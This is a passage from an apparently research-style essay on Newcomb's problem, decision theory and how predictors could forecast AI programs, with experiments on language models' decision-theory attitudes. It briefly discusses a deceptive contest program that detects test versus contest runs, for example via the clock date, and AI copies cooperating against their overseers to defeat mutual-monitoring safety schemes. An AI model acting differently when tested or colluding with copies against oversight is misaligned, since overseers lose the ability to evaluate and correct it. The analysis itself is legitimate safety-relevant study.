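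The problem with this view is its assumption that a person makes no decisions once something has determined everything she will do. If determinism is true, that happened long before she was born, so the assumption rules out the earlier decision as well as the later one. A compatibilist would reject the assumption anyway, since the chooser's thinking after the examination can still lead her to take one box or two, even if someone already knew what she would choose.

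### Precommitment and the free node

Even if the earlier decision is genuine, two-boxers can say that it belongs to a different problem. Choosing before the predictor examines you is precommitment, and CDT has always recommended precommitting to one box if you can. Nozick asked what to do when the boxes are already in front of you. Viger and colleagues quote Lewis's complaint that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million".

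MacDermott and colleagues reply that an agent can do what she would have committed herself to do, even if she never had the chance to make the commitment. In the transparent version, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, someone who takes both boxes whatever she sees has an expected payout of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Someone who takes one box when she sees the million and both when she doesn't has an expected payout of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. She needs only a habit of acting as she would have wanted to commit herself, without a contract or special willpower.

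These figures are a good reason to want the habit before the predictor examines you, but a weaker reason to act on it afterwards, when you can see the million and would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Suppose a two-boxer reads this argument after the examination and finds it convincing. If the predictor didn't foresee that she would read it, the argument costs her $1,000. If it did, its prediction took her response into account, and being someone who finds the argument convincing may have earned her the million.

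The precommitment objection is therefore strongest against Spohn's account, which requires the decision to come before the forecast. It is less effective against timeless decision theory and FDT, because the output of a computation has no date. Defenders of these theories can say that the agent is choosing now, in front of the boxes, and that the predictor worked out the output of the same computation earlier. A two-boxer then has to argue that this kind of dependence on the choice is irrelevant, since pointing out that the forecast came first is not enough.

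Yudkowsky complains that ordinary causal diagrams leave a blank where the causes of our decisions should be, but all of these diagrams are open to a similar objection, because an agent has to ignore the causes of whichever node it sets while it calculates. As a reply under Salamon's post explains, an agent that sets its act must treat the act as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. An agent that sets its circuitry must treat the circuitry the same way, so the upstream node becomes a free decision node again.

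As with CDT, this doesn't require anyone to believe in uncaused choices, since ignoring a node's causes may only be a way of calculating. But it means that moving the choice upstream preserves the predictor's skill only if the predictor responds to that node or to something downstream of it. Suppose the predictor forecasts from how the chooser's parents brought her up, and is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. If something set her circuitry without regard to her upbringing, the forecast would be independent of what she did, and the predictor's accuracies for one-boxing and two-boxing would again sum to 1.

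Viger and colleagues consider predictions made in the remote past and argue that one-boxing is still rational, because the predictor foresees the whole causal chain leading to the choice. But the decision is then only a late link in that chain, not the common cause, so a follower of CDT will take both boxes.

Timeless decision theory can deal with some of these cases. A person's upbringing may determine which computation her brain performs, but it doesn't determine the computation's output, any more than the factory that made a calculator determines the product of 678 and 987. If the predictor uses her upbringing to work out how she reasons, and then follows that reasoning to its conclusion, its forecast depends on the output, however early it makes the forecast. But if it relies only on the fact that children of philosophers usually take both boxes, without following her reasoning, then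 supposing a different output gives her no reason to expect a different forecast.

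## What the objections mean for reasoning about AI systems

To follow a person's reasoning to its conclusion, a predictor would have to simulate her brain, which nobody knows how to do. If the chooser is a computer program, the predictor can run the program. This answers some objections to Newcomb's problem, because they depend on facts about human beings, but others still apply in a new form.

### Running a copy

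Suppose a deterministic program reads a description of the boxes and prints either "one" or "both". An hour earlier, the predictor ran a copy of the program on the same description and filled the opaque box if the copy printed "one". The program and its copy must print the same word, so the forecast is certain to be right. Aaronson's doubts about copying brains don't apply, because a digital computer stores a program as ordinary bits, which anybody with access can copy exactly. A program designed to do the opposite of the forecast would need the forecast as input, and the opaque box keeps it hidden.

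Programmers can already build predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that store a copy of a learning program. One environment uses the copy to compute, at every step, what the program would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The method works only if the copy has had the same training as the original.

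Language models are harder to reproduce. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To reproduce a run exactly, a predictor needs:

- the same weights, which are the numbers that the model acquired in training
- the same input, including any instructions that the user doesn't see
- the same random seed, which fixes the pseudo-random numbers that determine which tokens the model picks
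- hardware and software that give the same result whenever they repeat a calculation

Outsiders may not even have the first of these. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies may replace the model behind a name without telling users. OpenAI lets users set a seed and gives them a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes, but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

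Reproducing a model's calculation is also harder than it sounds. At a "temperature" of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so the seed no longer matters. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that these runs can still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks.

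A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can differ each time the same request is sent, and this may change the order in which the software adds the numbers. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue that this is often why users get different answers. The company wrote software that avoids the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another system, LLM-42, checks outputs and redoes them where necessary, but only for requests that need to be reproducible.

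A predictor may not need any of this if the model is nearly certain to give one particular answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs on several kinds of processor. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. However, a model may write hundreds of words before it chooses, and one different word near the start can change everything after it.

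If the predictor has full access to a program, there is no good reason to deny that it could be accurate. Someone who knows only a model's name has to rely on statistics, much as Neal's predictor does.

### A model that one-boxes in 90% of runs

Suppose a language model takes one box in 90% of its runs on a certain prompt. The predictor knows nothing about the seed, so it runs the model once with a different one and forecasts whatever that run chooses. In 100 pairs of runs, we would expect:

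| | The predictor's run takes one box | The predictor's run takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The real run takes one box | 81 | 9 |
| The real run takes both boxes | 9 | 1 |

The two runs agree 82% of the time, but this does not show that the predictor is skilled. Out of 100 real runs, it is right about 81 of the 90 that one-box and only 1 of the 10 that two-box. These accuracies, 90% and 10%, add up to 1, as they must when the forecast and the choice are independent. Given the 90% rate of one-boxing, the real run's choice is no evidence about the forecast. The box has a 90% chance of being full either way, so the expected payout is $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both, and EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

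Running the model more often doesn't help. If the model one-boxes 90% of the time, a predictor that runs it 1,000 times and forecasts the more common choice will be right 90% of the time. But it will be right about practically every real run in which the model one-boxes and wrong about practically every run in which it two-boxes.

The sampling noise therefore acts as a free decision node, but only because the predictor doesn't have the seed. If the predictor uses the same seed and can reproduce the calculation, it will predict every run correctly, and the seed is then a common cause of the forecast and the choice. The model is the same in both cases, so whether its choice is "free" in this sense depends on what the predictor could copy.

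A model that knows it one-boxes 90% of the time is unusual, though. If it is unsure of its own rate, its choice is evidence about that rate, and so about what the predictor's run did. Let m be the average of the rates it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and let v be their variance. Then the probability of a one-boxing forecast is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by

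v / (m × (1 − m))

EDT recommends one-boxing when this difference exceeds 0.001. If the model is certain of its rate, v is zero. If it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, m is 1/2 and v is 1/12, so the difference is 1/3. The forecast then has a two-thirds chance of being right whichever choice the model makes, and EDT favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of about $667,000 compared with $334,000 for two-boxing.

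If the model then learns what it chose in n earlier runs, the difference shrinks to 1/(n + 3), whatever those choices were. After 997 runs, it is 0.001. Hardly any people could have that much evidence about their own choices, but a developer could easily give it to a model. The tickle defence relies on the chooser's self-knowledge, so it is more plausible for some AI systems than for people.

A deterministic program could in principle know even more about itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. What a program will print, given its code and input, is a logical truth. An ideal reasoner that knew its own code and input would therefore be certain of its choice before comparing the options, and by Levi's weak thesis it would have nothing to deliberate about. Real programs avoid this because they have to do the calculation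 to learn the result, but *Embedded Agency* warns that reasoners with limited powers may face the same problem.

### Advice for the program or the programmer

Mackie held that advice is useless to a chooser whose character has already settled the choice. A deterministic program seems to be the clearest example of such a chooser. But a deterministic chess program still compares moves and plays the one it rates highest, and if it compares them badly, somebody can rewrite it. So even if Mackie is right about people, it is worth asking whether an AI system compares its options well.

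Two participants in an online discussion of Newcomb's problem disagreed about what this implies. The first held that the problem assumes the choice causes the million to be there, but that nobody is allowed to call this causation. The second proposed a contest like Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. You submit a deterministic program, the organiser works out what it will do in a series of problems, including Newcomb's, and you keep its winnings. You wouldn't care whether the organiser predicts the program's choices by running it or analysing it mathematically. And if the stakes were high enough, you wouldn't submit a program that takes both boxes.

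The first participant replied that a machine that understood the setup would treat its choice as a cause of what is in the box, so under causal decision theory (CDT) it should take one box. Without that assumption it should take both, and we shouldn't be surprised if it then did badly. The best entry, if anybody could write it, would be a program that the organiser expects to one-box but that two-boxes.

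Both participants are right about what to submit. Submitting a program comes before the forecast and affects it, so even a follower of CDT will submit a one-boxer. It doesn't follow that the running program's output causes the forecast. Suppose a hardware fault changes the program's answer from "one" to "both" after the organiser has filled the box. The payout is $1,001,000, because the fault can't empty the box. A machine that treated its output as a cause of the forecast would calculate a payout of only $1,000 for answering "both".

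That false belief would still make the program win more in the contest, which gives the programmer a reason to install it. But it could lose money in other contests. If another organiser filled the boxes according to the programmer's nationality, without looking at the programs, a program that believed its output controlled the box's contents would give up $1,000 for nothing. The programmer could instead write a program that has accurate beliefs and one-boxes whenever it would have wanted to commit itself to doing so.

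The deceptive entry is impossible if the organiser first runs the program on exactly the input it will receive in the contest, because a deterministic program always responds to the same input in the same way. It could succeed only if the program could detect some difference between the test and the contest, such as the date on the computer's clock.

This also simplifies Neal's argument about a chooser who might be the predictor's simulation. The programmer can give the program the goal of maximising the real run's winnings. The possibility that it is the test run then counts in favour of one-boxing, even if the program isn't conscious and doesn't care about a twin's money.

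### Programs that learn from rewards

Most AI systems acquire their way of choosing in training, not from a programmer who has thought about Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. These programs keep an estimate of how much each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

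Their predictor knows the probability x with which the learner takes one box, but not how the random draw will turn out on a given round. It fills the opaque box with probability x. The prizes are 10 and 5 instead of $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10x
- Two-boxing: 10x + 5
- The learner's whole policy: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5), which comes to 5 + 5x

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, whatever x is. When x is 0.9, for example, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 14. The learner therefore two-boxes more often, x falls, and both actions earn less. If the learner settles on a policy, it will two-box every time and earn 5.

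Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy. Then every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. This condition is very close to Jeffrey's ratificationism. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing every time meets it. A learner that stopped experimenting could keep one-boxing, since it might never form an accurate estimate of what two-boxing earns.

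Their simulations used other games. In one, Death predicts how likely you are to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and chooses a city with the same probabilities. They adjusted the rewards so that the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs per setting, a learner reliably reached this policy if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, their runs supported the conjecture that some learners never settle on a policy.

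The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor can foresee. As Bell and colleagues note, if it forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the game is an ordinary learning problem. With R at 0.9 and the usual payoffs, one-boxing would earn more on average, so the same learner would come to one-box. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore favours whichever action earns more while the policy stays the same, rather than two-boxing as such, and that action is one-boxing when the predictor can foresee the random draw.

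A 2026 experiment produced a similar effect in a language model. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts that each described a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In most of the games, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers ran the model 16 times on each prompt, scored each run by how it would do on average against the others, and reinforced the runs that scored above the group's average.

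If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperating run averages 0.8 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) and a defecting run averages 1.8 (0.9 × 2). Training therefore rewards defection, even though a group earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about its attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. None of the training prompts mentioned decision theory. But the researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be when training commercial models.

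### What language models say they would do

Those 130 questions come from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, another 407 questions in the set have objectively correct answers. Someone who guessed at random would get 40% of them right.

In one example from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the question is whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she has a reason to. She would take both boxes if she saw the million, so an accurate predictor would leave it out. If she couldn't see the contents, she would take only one box, and the predictor would foresee that and put the million in.

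In results that Oesterheld and colleagues first reported in 2024, models that did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were also more likely to one-box, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*. Models have improved a great deal since then, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. So the best models can work out what each theory recommends, but this doesn't tell us what they would do themselves.

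The link between ability and attitudes has lasted. The correlation between scores on the 407 questions and a preference for answers that CDT rejects is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established why the link exists. Better reasoners may find the arguments for one-boxing more convincing, but newer models may also have trained on more text by people who favour it.

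These answers also don't show that the models follow EDT, because EDT and functional decision theory agree on most of the questions. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. The two theories give the same answer on 13 of them. Only two of the 17 have different answers because functional decision theory ignores what the agent has observed. So Opus was not simply following functional decision theory either.

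Other tests have been informal. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in June 2025 that every model tested chose one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found the same in early 2026 for seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The author then asked whether they would change their answers if the large prize were only $1,001. Two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes.

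The author seems wrong to suggest that a model that switches wasn't reasoning from principle. DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 0.99 and calculated that one-boxing would bring in $990.99 on average and two-boxing $1,010.01. With a prize this small, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 0.9995, so a consistent follower of EDT would switch. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which is harder to justify under any of the usual theories. A model that assumed a perfect predictor could stay with one box, since $1,001 is more than $1,000.

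The author also gave the models a version of the smoking example that illustrates the tickle defence. Every model that answered would smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit either functional decision theory or EDT combined with the tickle defence.

None of this is strong evidence about how the models would behave. They were answering questions about a famous puzzle with no money at stake, and small changes in wording can change their answers. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes at first but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* adds that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

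One reader of the 2026 test thought that the models one-box because they know they are deterministic programs whose answers a predictor could foresee perfectly. The author replied that nearly all of them run at a temperature above zero, so a predictor could foresee only the distribution of their answers. That is true unless the predictor has the random seed used in sampling, in which case it could foresee the exact answer. The usual wording of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify whether the predictor has the seed.

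### Is Newcomb's problem a good model for AI?

MacDermott and colleagues argue that decision theory matters more for AI systems than for people. People hardly ever meet exact copies of themselves or predictors that foresee everything they do, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes these problems as ones where the world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces". For example, two shops might use the same model to set their prices, and each copy would have to decide whether to start a price war with the other.

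MacDermott and colleagues also think the answer could affect safety. Some proposals for keeping AI systems honest have several agents watch one another and report misbehaviour. These proposals rely on the agents defecting against one another, as CDT recommends in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents that follow EDT or functional decision theory might instead cooperate with their copies against the people overseeing them.

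This is a good reason to take exact copies seriously, but most AI systems that interact won't be exact copies in identical situations. They may have different instructions, histories or weights. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea of treating exact copies as completely under the agent's "logical control", but it is much less clear how much control an agent should think it has over an approximate copy.

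Frequent agreement between two systems doesn't establish that one's choice is evidence about the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures the similarity of two agents by how often they give the same answers to DTBench questions, and notes that two agents answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. A higher figure shows similar tendencies. But the two runs in the sampling example agreed 82% of the time, even though neither run's choice was evidence about the other's once the 90% rate was known.

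Calling a situation "Newcomb-like" before specifying how the prediction works can also be misleading. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is always careful. Suppose a journey takes 32 minutes in a careful car and 30 in an aggressive one, as long as other drivers can't tell which style a car is using. If people learn that these cars always give way, they start cutting in front of them, and the journey takes 40 minutes. A company that chose each car's style at random every morning would conclude that careful driving adds two minutes, but adopting it as a known policy would add ten.

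Ordinary causal modelling can deal with this. The company's policy causes drivers to expect careful cars, and their expectations cause the delay. To measure the whole effect, the company could use careful cars in some cities and aggressive ones in others, long enough for drivers to notice. CDT gives the right advice if the company evaluates the policy rather than one car's behaviour on one day. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that game theory could model many such cases, with the company moving first and drivers responding, although real drivers may not respond rationally.

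*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that CDT and EDT agents both fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. But either agent can have an accurate causal diagram, since the two theories differ only in how they use it.

Developers are in a better position than either agent because they can often choose which node to change. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, MacDermott and colleagues distinguish changing one agent's compiled program from changing how the shared source code compiles everywhere. An engineer can do something like either by editing one running copy, which leaves the other unchanged, or by editing the shared file before anyone installs it, which changes both. These are ordinary physical interventions, so a developer who follows CDT and cares about the copies' combined winnings has a reason to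 make both cooperate.

The developer is in a similar position to the government Sjölander imagines, and she should release models that one-box if this makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to forecast one-boxing. A running copy is in a different position, because it can't edit the shared file and the predictor has already acted. Followers of EDT and CDT still disagree about what that copy should do.
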